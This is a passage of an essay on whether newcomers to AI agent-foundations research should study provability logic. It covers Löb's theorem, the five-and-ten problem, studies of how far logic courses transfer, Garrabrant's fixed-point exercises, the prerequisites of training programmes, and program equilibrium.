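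The objection therefore did not apply to the proposal it was meant to refute, although neither proposal overcomes the Löbian obstacle. In ordinary English, both proposals sound like "the agent assumes that it is consistent". Writing them with a box, the symbol for provability, shows that the axiom is a statement inside the theory, while the rule for acting is a fact about the agent, outside the theory.

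### Five dollars or ten

People who study Löb's theorem also learn to notice when a belief makes itself true. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take and keep either a $5 note or a $10 note. A is its choice, and U is the money it receives. The agent knows these rules and its own source code.

Let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

The agent takes the $5 if PA proves S, and otherwise takes the $10. This looks like a cautious design, since the agent accepts the smaller note only if it has a proof that the larger one would leave it with nothing. It takes the $5 all the same:

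1. If PA proves S, the agent's code makes it take the $5. PA can follow the code, so PA proves □S → A = 5.
2. If A = 5, then U = 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. If A = 5, then "A = 10" is false. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true whatever its second part says. So A = 10 → U = 0 is true as well.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3, so it proves A = 5 → S. Together with step 1, this gives □S → S.
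5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

PA proves "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", which is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The proof rests only on how the agent reacts to proofs. Most people would expect it to rest on some fact about the $10 note, such as that it is a forgery.

The levels make the circularity easier to see. If the agent takes the $10, it gets $10 and S is false, so S is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. The agent's rule therefore amounts to A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5), which is Henkin's sentence and has the solution ⊤.

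*Spurious Counterfactuals*, a reference page Demski last edited in 2022, gives these conditionals their name. They are evaluations that make an action look bad and can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling.

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, sets out a similar derivation in numbered steps and doubts that it is valid, because of the step from □S to the agent's taking the $5. That step is sound for the agent above, whose code guarantees it, but the doubt is reasonable for other designs. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10 directly from the rules of the game. An agent that stopped at the first proof ranking the two notes might first find one that correctly ranks the $10 higher, and take the $10. A proof of S would then come too late to affect the choice, and that step would fail. The danger therefore depends on the order in which an agent searches for proofs and on how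 much it knows about that order.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will *not* take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action.

Under this rule, the agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take. If PA proves only truths, the agent never has to do this, because taking the action would make a theorem false. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent will refuse the $10, so it can no longer prove A = 10 → U = 0 by first proving that A = 10 is false.

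Suppose the agent applies the chicken rule to the $5, then to the $10, and then follows its old rule. At level 0 every boxed statement is true, including "PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $5", so the agent takes the $5. At level 1 that statement is false, because the agent took the $5 at level 0. "PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10" is still true there, so the agent takes the $10. From level 2 upwards both statements are false, so the agent follows its old rule. S was false at level 1, so □S is false and the agent takes the $10.

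The repair fails on a slightly harder problem, in which the $10 is in a box that opens only if PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) is consistent. An agent that chooses the $10 gets nothing if the box stays shut. Anyone who trusts PA expects the box to open. "PA+1 is inconsistent" is equivalent to □□⊥, which is true at levels 0 and 1 and false at every higher level. At level 1 the chicken rule again makes the agent take the $10, but the box stays shut and the agent gets nothing. S is therefore true at levels 0 and 1, so □S is true at level 2 and the agent takes the $5, as it does at every higher level.

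| Agent and problem | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, $10 on the table | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Chicken rule added, $10 on the table | $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Chicken rule added, $10 in the box | $5 | $10, receives $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

An agent that reasons in PA can't prove that PA+1 is consistent, so it could defensibly decline the bet. But this agent *proves* that choosing the $10 would bring it nothing, which isn't what would happen. The chicken rule guarantees only that the agent takes the $10 at some level. At that level PA "proves" something false about the agent, and the box may behave differently there than in reality.

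Another repair reorders the search so that the agent looks first for a proof that some action brings the best possible outcome, then for the next best, and so on. A self-fulfilling proof of the best outcome does no harm, because the agent gets what it has proved. This solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule, but a calculation with levels shows that it fails on the box in the same way.

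A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a more drastic solution. If the proof system lacks the agent's source code, it can't get from □S to the agent's choice, and the spurious proof disappears. But this separates the agent's decision from the world it reasons about, which removes the kind of self-reference that LaVictoire wanted to understand.

A deterministic program takes only one action. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that to consider any other action, such an agent has to reason about what would follow from something logically impossible. It discusses two approaches, one using graphs and the other proof search. The "if … then" of formal logic works poorly here because it makes every claim about what would follow from the rejected action true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to agents that are part of the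 world they act on, still presents the design of such agents as a set of unsolved problems.

These repairs are also hard to learn about. Soares points readers to a technical paper on agents that know their own search order and calls its solution "somewhat unsatisfactory". In the discussion of *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, one participant says they looked for a good introduction to the chicken rule and found none. A newcomer may have to work this lesson out from Löb's theorem.

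### The same mistake in a market

Spurious counterfactuals also arise without proofs, which supports LaVictoire's reply about the streetlight. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 uses a logical inductor and takes the action with the highest expected payoff at the market's prices. A trader with most of the wealth bets that the $10 would pay nothing if the agent took it, and the resulting price leads the agent to take the $5. The agent never takes the $10, so the bet is never tested. As *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

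The post identifies this as the same problem as spurious proofs. It also compares the chicken rule to a common remedy in learning theory, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random. If the agent sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses money on its false prediction. Someone who already knew the five-and-ten problem would have had a good chance of spotting the trader's trick.

But somebody trained in learning theory might have spotted it too. Courses on the subject teach early on that a learner who underrates a lever may never pull it, and so never find out how much it pays. Provability logic adds a case in which the agent lacks no data. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows every rule of the game and still reasons its way to taking $5 instead of $10.

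### Do logic courses improve reasoning outside the course?

Since Plato's time, teachers have claimed that some demanding subjects improve reasoning in general. Psychologists call this the theory of formal discipline, and the evidence for it is weak and mixed.

The best-known negative result is from Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver in 1986. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) describes the experiment. Participants received 40 hours of training in the logic of "if … then", including valid inferences and common fallacies, but the training produced no significant improvement on four selection tasks. In a selection task, a person sees four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule.

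According to a summary of a later research grant on Grantome, a grant database, teaching people formal rules did not help even immediately afterwards, but teaching them practical patterns of reasoning, such as how permissions and obligations work, helped for at least a week or two.

Critics have since questioned whether selection tasks measure reasoning with conditionals. *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?* (Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis, 2016) therefore used a more sophisticated test of abstract conditional reasoning on students taking a course in formal logic. Students who had studied logic before improved significantly, but beginners did not. Logic may help only after a certain amount of exposure, or people who choose a second logic course may be better at learning from one.

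Other researchers tested 116 first-year students before and after university courses in symbolic logic. The students changed their strategies for solving syllogisms, but their performance improved only moderately, even though the task was very close to what the courses taught.

The largest study, Quintana and Schunn's *Who Benefits From a Foundational Logic Course?* (2019), followed the grades of 14,771 students at the University of Pittsburgh, most of them interested in science or health careers. Of these, 588 passed an introductory logic course after their first semester. Quintana and Schunn compared how these students' grades and the other students' grades changed over time, leaving out the grade for logic itself. Grade averages are in points on a 0 to 4 scale, and grades in particular subjects are in standard deviations (SD).

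| Outcome | Estimated effect of the logic course |
|---|---|
| Grade average, all students | +0.07 points (about 0.10 SD) |
| Grade average, weakest quarter at entry | +0.13 points (about 0.18 SD) |
| Grade average, middle two quarters | no significant change |
| Grade average, strongest quarter at entry | +0.08 points (about 0.12 SD) |
| Mathematics, all students | +0.13 SD |
| Mathematics, strongest quarter at entry | +0.30 SD |
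| Natural sciences, all students | +0.05 SD, not significant |
| Social sciences, all students | −0.03 SD, not significant |

In Quintana and Schunn's checks, students who took a course in world music showed no significant gain, and the effect of logic grew when the analysis accounted for the difficulty of students' other courses. But the study did not assign students to logic at random, and it left out those who failed or withdrew.

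The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. Quintana and Schunn estimated it separately for students who took logic in their second semester, their third, and so on up to the eighth. The average of these estimates, weighted by the number of students, is about 0.24 points, more than three times the overall estimate. The result for mathematics among all students is only just statistically significant, and it is one of fifteen estimates by subject and ability. The study gives some support to the idea that logic helps with mathematics, but almost none to the idea that it helps across all subjects.

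Excluding students who failed may matter a good deal, because failure rates in introductory logic courses tend to be high, according to the philosopher Helen Beebee. She writes that philosophy departments regard these courses as basic training, while many students find them difficult and apparently pointless.

### Learning the wrong "if"

Attridge and Inglis also ran their own study, which bears on the five-and-ten problem. They tested 44 English sixth-form students who were studying mathematics and 38 who were studying literature without mathematics, at the start and end of one school year. The test contained 32 abstract inferences from statements of the form "if p then q". The mathematics students' answers changed more, although their syllabus contained no logic. Of 929 examination questions that Attridge and Inglis checked, only one contained an explicit "if … then" sentence. The mathematics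 students began with higher scores on reasoning tests, and Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this.

The students moved towards what psychologists call the defective conditional, on which "if p then q" is irrelevant when p is false, rather than towards the logician's conditional, which is true whenever p is false. On the defective conditional, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is not true once the agent has taken the $5, so the spurious proof fails at step 3.

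So the agent goes wrong by reading "if" the way logic courses teach it. Switching to the defective reading would not be enough to fix this, because the agent would still need some estimate of what the $10 is worth. But a student who finds step 3 absurd has a sound instinct, and a logic course that only trains it away does some harm. A good course would explain why logicians use their conditional and where it misleads.

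### Better evidence for statistics

Training in statistics has a better record. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that teaching people abstract statistical rules affected their reasoning about many subjects. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett) compared graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found large effects for psychology and medicine. *Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) reviewed this research and concluded that even brief formal training in rules of inference may improve everyday reasoning.

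The evidence that studying statistics improves reasoning outside the classroom is stronger than the evidence for provability logic. This weakens the case for recommending provability logic to newcomers as general mental training.

More recent work may help explain why logic courses transfer so poorly. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (Braithwaite and Rafferty, 2025) proposes that deductive reasoning depends heavily on being able to think of specific examples of a general possibility and sort them correctly. If this is right, someone who has worked through the five-and-ten problem and the match between two FairBots may spot a similar case more easily than someone who has only memorised the axioms of GL.

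None of these studies tested alignment researchers, taught provability logic or measured whether people notice self-reference. The participants most like a typical newcomer to agent foundations were the students who had already taken logic courses and the strongest students at Pittsburgh. Both groups improved, but at abstract inference and mathematics, which such a newcomer can usually do well already.

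It therefore makes sense to assume little transfer until somebody shows more. Provability logic clearly teaches people to solve problems about provability, and cases like the market suggest that some of its examples are useful elsewhere. That it makes people more careful thinkers in general is only a hope. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by teaching Löb's theorem to one group and learning theory to another for the same number of hours, then giving both groups unfamiliar problems that contain a self-fulfilling belief.

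### What people say about their own courses

Without such a test, newcomers rely on what other people tell them. *Is epistemic logic useful for agent foundations?* is a forum question from someone deciding whether to attend a summer school on logic. Epistemic logic, the modal logic of knowledge and belief, is related to provability logic but has different axioms. The questioner noted that MIRI relied heavily on logic, but that epistemic logic was not in its research guide or, as far as they could tell, in its papers.

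All three answers were favourable. One respondent compared a valuable but neglected tool to a bargain that other investors have missed, but warned that other researchers may not see the merit of work done with it. Another argued that AI safety researchers pay too little attention to epistemology, so understanding it better would be useful whatever MIRI was doing. Only the third described taking such courses, and had found epistemic logic useful in a later course on multi-agent systems, for example in working out how much information agents must exchange to share a set of secrets.

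The last of these is the most useful because it names a problem and explains how the logic helped. But it is one student's report that one course helped with another, and the same person taught both. None of the three mentions a research result that depended on logic. People who enjoyed a logic course are also more likely to answer a question like this than people who dropped one.

The same student describes a mathematician who had spent decades on undecidable problems before turning to AI. The mathematician claimed he could now tell "almost instantaneously" which theories would work for artificial general intelligence. Long practice with impossibility results may well make someone quick to see that a proposal can't work. But the anecdote doesn't include any of his verdicts, so we can't check whether he was right.

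A humbler account from a reader of a popular introduction to these problems is more convincing. The reader found the step from Löb's theorem to spurious counterfactuals harder than any other, and thought this might be because they had never properly absorbed the theorem. A few hours with the proof and the five-and-ten problem could probably fill that specific gap.

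## The case for learning a small part

A researcher could learn only the basics of provability logic, along with those of many other subjects, rather than skip it or study it in depth. Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers who developed logical induction, described this approach most clearly in *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). People sometimes asked him what mathematics to study to get into agent foundations, and his first answer was that the introductory class in every subfield had helped him and later classes had helped much less. His second answer was to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems.

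Garrabrant considers the two answers very similar, because fixed-point theorems occur throughout mathematics. *Fixed Point Discussion*, the commentary that follows his exercises, divides pure mathematics into algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics, and picks an important fixed-point theorem from each. Learning these theorems introduces someone to all five fields.

### Three families of theorems

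A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. Garrabrant sorts the theorems that guarantee fixed points into topological, iterative and diagonal ones.

Topological theorems show that a fixed point exists without showing where it is. Take f(x) = 1 − x² for x between 0 and 1. Since f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, f(x) starts above x and ends below it. The function is continuous, so f(x) must equal x somewhere in between (at about 0.618). Brouwer's theorem extends this to higher dimensions, for example to any continuous function from a filled square to itself. A commenter on Garrabrant's discussion mentions a computable function of this kind with no computable fixed point. A function can also have several fixed points, with no principled way to choose among them. Brouwer's theorem is used to prove that the prices in logical induction exist, and a stronger version, Kakutani's, is used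 to do the same for reflective oracles and the probability function that describes itself.

With iterative theorems, you find the fixed point by applying the function repeatedly. For f(x) = x/2 + 1, starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, the only fixed point. Banach's theorem guarantees this convergence to a single fixed point whenever the function shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some constant factor. The function 1 − x² doesn't shrink distances this way, and starting from 0 it alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

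Diagonal theorems construct a fixed point by giving a program its own code. For any f, we can write a program g that takes the code of a program x, runs x on that code, and applies f to the result, so that g(x) = f(x(x)). Running g on its own code gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. Garrabrant calls this a weird trick and says that every diagonal theorem looks like it. The family includes quines, the halting problem, Gödel's and Tarski's theorems, and Löb's theorem. In agent foundations, it covers the Löbian obstacle and the cooperation between FairBots.

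Garrabrant's discussion leaves out the fixed-point theorem of GL, which resembles the iterative theorems more than the diagonal ones. The diagonal lemma is what gives PA a sentence p with p ↔ ¬□p, but the levels can then solve the equation by repetition. Start with any guess, such as "p is true at every level", and keep replacing the guess with the values of ¬□p:

| Round | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
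|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |

The value at each level depends only on the levels below, so two guesses that agree on the lowest n levels will agree on the lowest n + 1 after another round. Each round brings the guesses closer together, as in Banach's theorem, and this is why GL's solutions are unique. Garrabrant's advice leads a newcomer to Löb's theorem but not quite to calculating in GL.

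### One exercise from the diagonal set

The diagonal set has thirteen exercises. The eleventh is to prove Löb's theorem from the diagonal lemma and the three facts about the box (necessitation, distribution and iteration). An early exercise, slightly reworded below, contains the idea behind most of the others.

Let S and T be nonempty sets. Suppose g assigns to each member of S a function from S to T, and leaves out no such function. Let f be any function from T to T. Describe a fixed point of f.

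1. For any member s of S, g(s) is a function on S, so it can take s itself as input. This gives g(s)(s), a member of T.
2. Define a new function h from S to T by h(s) = f(g(s)(s)).
3. Since g leaves out no function from S to T, there is some a in S with g(a) = h.
4. Put a into both sides. Then g(a)(a) = h(a) = f(g(a)(a)), so g(a)(a) is a fixed point of f.

If f has no fixed point, then no such g can exist. For example, suppose T contains only "yes" and "no", and f swaps them. Then f has no fixed point, so no set S can be matched up with all the yes/no functions on S. This is Cantor's theorem, which implies that some infinities are larger than others.

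The next exercises repeat the argument for computer programs. No computable g can assign a yes/no program that always halts to every string and cover every function that such programs compute. If a program could tell whether any given program halts on any given input, we could build such a g. It would treat each string as a program and assign it a new program that answers "yes" if the original halts on the input with the output "yes", and "no" otherwise. Since such a g can't exist, no program can solve the halting problem.

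In arithmetic, the same four steps prove the diagonal lemma, the only outside result used in the proof of Löb's theorem. Let S be the formulas with one free variable, let T be the sentences, and let f turn any sentence ψ into the sentence "ψ has property Q". Provable equivalence replaces equality. Step 3 needs only the function h to correspond to a formula a, and it does, because PA can describe the mechanical task of substituting a formula's code number into the formula itself. Substituting a's code number into a gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "ψ has property Q". For Löb's theorem, Q is the property "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

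A newcomer who finishes the diagonal set can prove Löb's theorem from scratch, which is slightly more than they need for an acquaintance with the subject. But they will not have seen levels, trees or the rule for working out whether each of two modal agents cooperates with the other.

### How cheap is Garrabrant's advice?

Garrabrant says that the exercises need little more than a first course in each subject, and that readers can look up most unfamiliar terms. This was too optimistic for at least one reader, who was working backwards from the exercises to a list of textbooks and asked for a better way. Another asked how long a programmer with basic algebra and statistics, studying two hours a day, would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. Someone replied that they had started the year in the same position and could now work their way through logical induction.

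Garrabrant's two answers differ more in the time they require than he suggests. Five introductory courses, one for each field of pure mathematics, would take about 950 to 1,125 hours at 7.5 European credits each, which is more than three years for a newcomer with 300 hours a year. The exercises would probably take someone with some university mathematics a few weeks. He also offers a quicker route, which is to skip to the discussion, learn the theorems from Wikipedia and use them to start reading MIRI's papers, though this spoils the exercises.

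The advice to stop early rests on one researcher's experience. Garrabrant's best-known result depends on a fixed-point theorem, and he says such theorems are central to *his* way of thinking about agent foundations. Someone who works on natural latents would probably choose a different list. But the reasoning applies more widely. A first course teaches a field's vocabulary and typical problems, which a newcomer needs to recognise when a research question belongs to that field. Later courses are mostly useful to people who already know they will use the field.

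### How MIRI's own advice changed

Soares's reading list for MIRI required less logic than its list of subjects suggests. It began with basics such as set theory, computability and logic, and probability, and Soares often recommended only the first few chapters of a book. Readers were then meant to choose one research topic to study in depth. Provability logic was listed under decision theory, where MIRI's models used it heavily. First-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there is", was listed under self-improving agents. Readers who chose to work on how machines could learn human values did not need either.

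Soares also warned readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". He advised them to skip what they already knew, change topics if one didn't interest them, and drop textbooks they disliked. He meant the guide to help people find out where they could contribute.

He presented his reason for recommending formal logic to people studying self-improvement as temporary. He expected that a machine would need a way to be confident in a cleverer successor without complete proof, but no theory of that kind of uncertainty existed yet, so proofs were the best formalism available. MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015. Logical induction offered such a theory in 2016, so by the guide's own reasoning, part of its case for logic stopped applying within about a year.

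In March 2019, MIRI added a note with new recommendations. Programmers could apply for its workshops and engineering jobs without knowing anything about its research. People who wanted to understand the research should start with *Embedded Agency*, and those who wanted problems to work on should try Garrabrant's exercises. For a typical newcomer, provability logic went from a subject with its own textbook to an exercise or two in a problem set. In a June 2022 note, MIRI said it was hiring less and sent readers to general guides on how to start alignment research. MIRI never told people to stop learning provability logic, and the old list is still on the page below the notes.

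Other teachers had built on the older advice. RAISE's standalone online *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* mostly covered set theory, computability and logic, which its organisers described as related to MIRI's research. They hoped to add machine learning later.

### What programmes ask for now

Newcomers today usually enter the field through a fellowship, a seminar or a university course. The table covers six such programs that ran or took applications in 2025 and 2026.

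| Programme | What it asks of newcomers | Does it require or teach Löb's theorem or GL? |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's stream at MATS | Proofs, probability, expected utility | Names neither |
| Iliad Intensive | Strong mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | Teaches Löb's theorem within a one-day module; does not name GL |
| AFFINE seminar | Interest in the alignment problem; newcomers preferred | Names neither in its call or its retrospective |
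| Fields Institute course | No formal prerequisites | Names neither; covers open-source game theory in one week |
| Dovetail fellowship | Readiness for research at the level of graduate mathematics | Names neither |
| Gergely and Kōshin's learning theory course | The skill of a university mathematics student | Names neither |

The MATS page *Abram Demski*, where Demski recruits fellows, gives the most detailed requirements. Applicants must be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency with probability and expected utility. Demski would also like them to know updateless decision theory and, less importantly, logical induction. He judges applicants roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, because someone with little philosophy may struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

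His fellows could still encounter Löb's theorem indirectly. Soares's guide lists a post about self-fulfilling spurious proofs and a paper on playing chicken with the universe among its readings on updateless decision theory. Anyone who studies that theory from its original sources will need to understand why the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5.

The Iliad Intensive comes closest to carrying out Garrabrant's advice. It is a full-time course of four weeks, and Iliad describes it as twenty modules, one for each working day, with about six and a half hours of learning in each. According to the materials that Iliad released in May 2026, the day on agent foundations has six parts:

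- coherence arguments, which derive a utility function from consistent preferences
- Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle
- tiling agents and reasoning about smarter successors
- logical induction
- functional and updateless decision theory
- the thermodynamics of optimisation

If each part gets equal time, Löb's theorem and tiling together take a little over two of the course's roughly 130 hours. That must be only an introduction, even for the mathematicians and physicists Iliad recruits. The course's technical prerequisites include deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science, but not logic. A prospective applicant who had taken calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis asked whether that was enough. The organisers replied that it probably would have been for the April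 2026 course, which took 16 of 40 applicants.

Hovhannes Grigoryan's lecture *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (2026) is similarly brief. Grigoryan expects students to derive Löb's theorem and identify the Löbian obstacle by the end of a single chapter.

The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course for up to 60 students, lists probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic among its sources of techniques. Its seventh week includes open-source game theory, the study of programs that can read each other's code, and its suggested reading includes the Iliad materials. Students who pursue either will probably encounter Löb's theorem.

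Dovetail, a small agent foundations research group, works with different mathematics. Dovetail (2025) lists dynamical systems, probability, information theory, measure theory and ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long periods. Its sample projects include extending a theorem about control and entropy to several time steps and solving an open problem on natural latents. Dovetail (2026) lists the same main fields and again asks for no particular knowledge beyond mathematical maturity.

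The learning theory courses leave out logic too. Gergely and Kōshin offered 24 hours of teaching and exercises over six weeks in 2025, on topics such as bandits, Markov decision processes and the number of examples a learner needs. They used two problems to select students, and said they wanted mathematical dexterity rather than knowledge of any field. Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list*, which she uses with the researchers she mentors, recommends books on computational complexity, probability, functional analysis and learning theory. For many of these books it recommends only a few chapters, much as Soares did. Kosoy and Garrabrant would teach different subjects, but both expect newcomers to read selectively.

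Outside agent foundations, Harvard (2025) required proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning for its course on AI safety.

### Recognising a problem or solving it

AFFINE is harder to classify, because its participants largely teach one another. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* invited up to 30 people to spend a month near Prague in spring 2026. Participants could work through a list of concepts, then explain to others what they had learned. The mentors included Demski and Kosoy. The organisers asked participants not to aim for research results, because they thought rushing to produce papers pushes newcomers towards easier and less important problems.

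In its retrospective, AFFINE gives a reason for this that also supports learning only a small part of the logic. AI systems improve fastest at well-specified problems with easily checked answers, so the scarce human skill will be finding the right question. Demski told the organisers that a recent Claude model had passed some kind of tipping point in how well it helped him keep making progress.

Calculation in GL is extremely well specified, and an ordinary program could already do it for modal agents in 2014. If AFFINE is right, knowing when a question is about provability will stay valuable longer than being able to answer it by hand. But AFFINE also warns that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they cannot do themselves. A researcher who asks a machine to analyse a new modal agent needs at least enough working knowledge of GL to tell whether the machine wrote down the right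 formula.

### Why entry requirements are weak evidence

Mentors' requirements list what they screen for, and may leave out something useful because fellows can learn it later. The MATS stream described in *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* works on singular learning theory, but its mentors do not expect applicants to know any. They look for evidence of research ability and ask those who pass the first round to read up on the theory. Similarly, Demski's fellows may use Löb's theorem even though it is not on his list. Iliad teaches the theorem but does not require applicants to know any logic.

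A programme also has to attract applicants. Dovetail points out that few people know much about agent foundations before they join. A long list of required subjects would therefore exclude nearly everyone. A syllabus also reflects what its teachers happen to know. Iliad reports that its choice of topics did not convince every participant in April.

A comparison of research by people who had and had not studied logic would be better evidence, but no programme has published one, and most are too young to do so. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes an earlier round in which the mentor accepted three people from 14 applications and added a fourth from a previous project. Some applicants knew too little mathematics, some knew so much that the mentor could not help them, and others had different interests. The mentor does not mention logic as a reason for rejecting anyone.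 By mid-February the fellows had together worked about 1,000 hours and produced several explanatory posts and two small original results, but no papers.

According to that report, new people took about three months to get up to speed, both in this fellowship and in the one earlier project that the mentor had led. Dovetail's later calls give a figure of roughly six weeks. The 10 to 20 hours needed for acquaintance with provability logic are a small fraction of either period, while deep training could take as long as the whole introduction to the field.

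### Is a little logic dangerous?

Logicians have reason to worry about people who learn only a rough summary of a theorem, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem is the notorious case. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that it shows human minds can do what no machine can, and Grigoryan makes refuting this argument one of the five aims of his lecture. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* explains the mistake. A sentence that one theory cannot prove is provable in a stronger theory, and a machine can use the stronger theory as well as a person can. Penrose is an accomplished mathematician, so more study does not guarantee that someone will avoid such mistakes. Learning exactly what the theorem covers does help, and it takes little time.

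PrudentBot is a more troubling example for the middle position. Someone who knew only Löb's theorem and the match between two FairBots might well run PrudentBot's extra test in plain PA, and that small change makes two copies defect against each other. Finding the error takes a calculation with levels, which requires working knowledge. A newcomer who stops at acquaintance can safely read about such agents, but should treat any new agent they design as a guess until somebody has done the calculation.

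Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that even a little logic is unnecessary. Somebody could complete a fellowship at Dovetail or a course in learning theory without needing Löb's theorem. The short time required is not enough of an answer, because many other subjects can be sampled just as quickly. Sampling twenty of them at 10 to 20 hours each would take 200 to 400 hours, which could use up a year with 300 hours for study.

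Löb's theorem needs some advantage over the other nineteen. It has one for people who have studied computer science, because they already know the diagonal trick from the halting problem and have only the box left to learn. For everyone else, the case depends on how likely they are to meet a problem about self-reference and how much time they would lose by not recognising it. If the chance is 10%, fifteen hours of study would have to save 150 hours when the problem came up, about a month of full-time work, to be worthwhile. A two-hour introduction like Iliad's would have to save only 20. On these numbers, the short introduction is easy to justify, but fifteen hours is a closer call for someone who has already settled on a line of research in which agents rarely reason about themselves, such as natural abstractions.

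## Whether other methods reach the same results

One of the best reasons to learn GL has been that it explains how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. That reason is weaker if programs can cooperate just as well without proofs.

### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and then acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a different program while the others keep theirs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and proved which payoffs such equilibria can produce. The players must be able to reach the payoffs by acting independently, possibly at random, and each player must receive at least their minimax payoff, the most they can get when everyone else acts to hold them down.

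This allows many different outcomes. Suppose two players get 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The minimax payoff is 1. In *49*, an interview by Filan (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games, gave the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always defect.

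Tennenholtz's programs enforce such deals by comparing source code, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. Later researchers wanted equilibria that depend on what the programs do. Nobody has settled on a formal definition of this robustness, and Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist at a conference found the lack of one strange.

### Copying a simulated opponent

Two programs that simulate each other before they act will never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a program known as the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

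Suppose ε = 0.1 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two copies of the program meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so the average chain has ten runs, counting the first. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players cooperate and get 3.

A program that always defects gets 5 when the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, its average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so its author would have done better to cooperate. With ε = 0.01, the defector would get only 1.04, but two cooperating copies of FairBot would need about a hundred runs.

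How large can ε be? A constant defector averages 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above 1/2. But a program that defects only *sometimes* is harder to deter. Suppose it defects with probability q. The simulation catches it with probability (1 − ε)q, independently of what it does in the real game, and its average payoff is

3 + q(2 − 3(1 − ε)) − (1 − ε)q²

If ε is above 1/3, the middle term is positive and a program gains by defecting with a small enough probability q. With ε = 0.4, for example, a constant defector gets 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. The true limit is therefore 1/3. No cleverer program can gain by defecting when ε is below this limit, because the ε-grounded FairBot responds only to how often its opponent cooperates with it.

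For general payoffs, write T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The same algebra gives two conditions:

ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)  and  ε ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

The first condition deters constant defection and the second deters rare defection. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the bound 2/3 for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both conditions yield that bound, so this example doesn't distinguish between them.

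The second condition also rules out the method if T is 6 instead of 5, because the bound is then 0 and no positive ε works. A program that defects very rarely gains 3 each time it defects and loses 3 each time a simulation catches it, but simulations catch it less often than it defects, so it gains overall. FairBot doesn't have this weakness because it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it always defects against a program that defects even 1% of the time.

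### Running a program or proving something about it

Simulation has a large practical advantage because an ordinary computer can run a neural network even if nobody can prove much about what the network will do. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* says that proving facts about arbitrary programs is beyond its author's skills and that simulation is more intuitive, though it warns about long run times. Levine reports that supporters of simulation also consider it "less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem.

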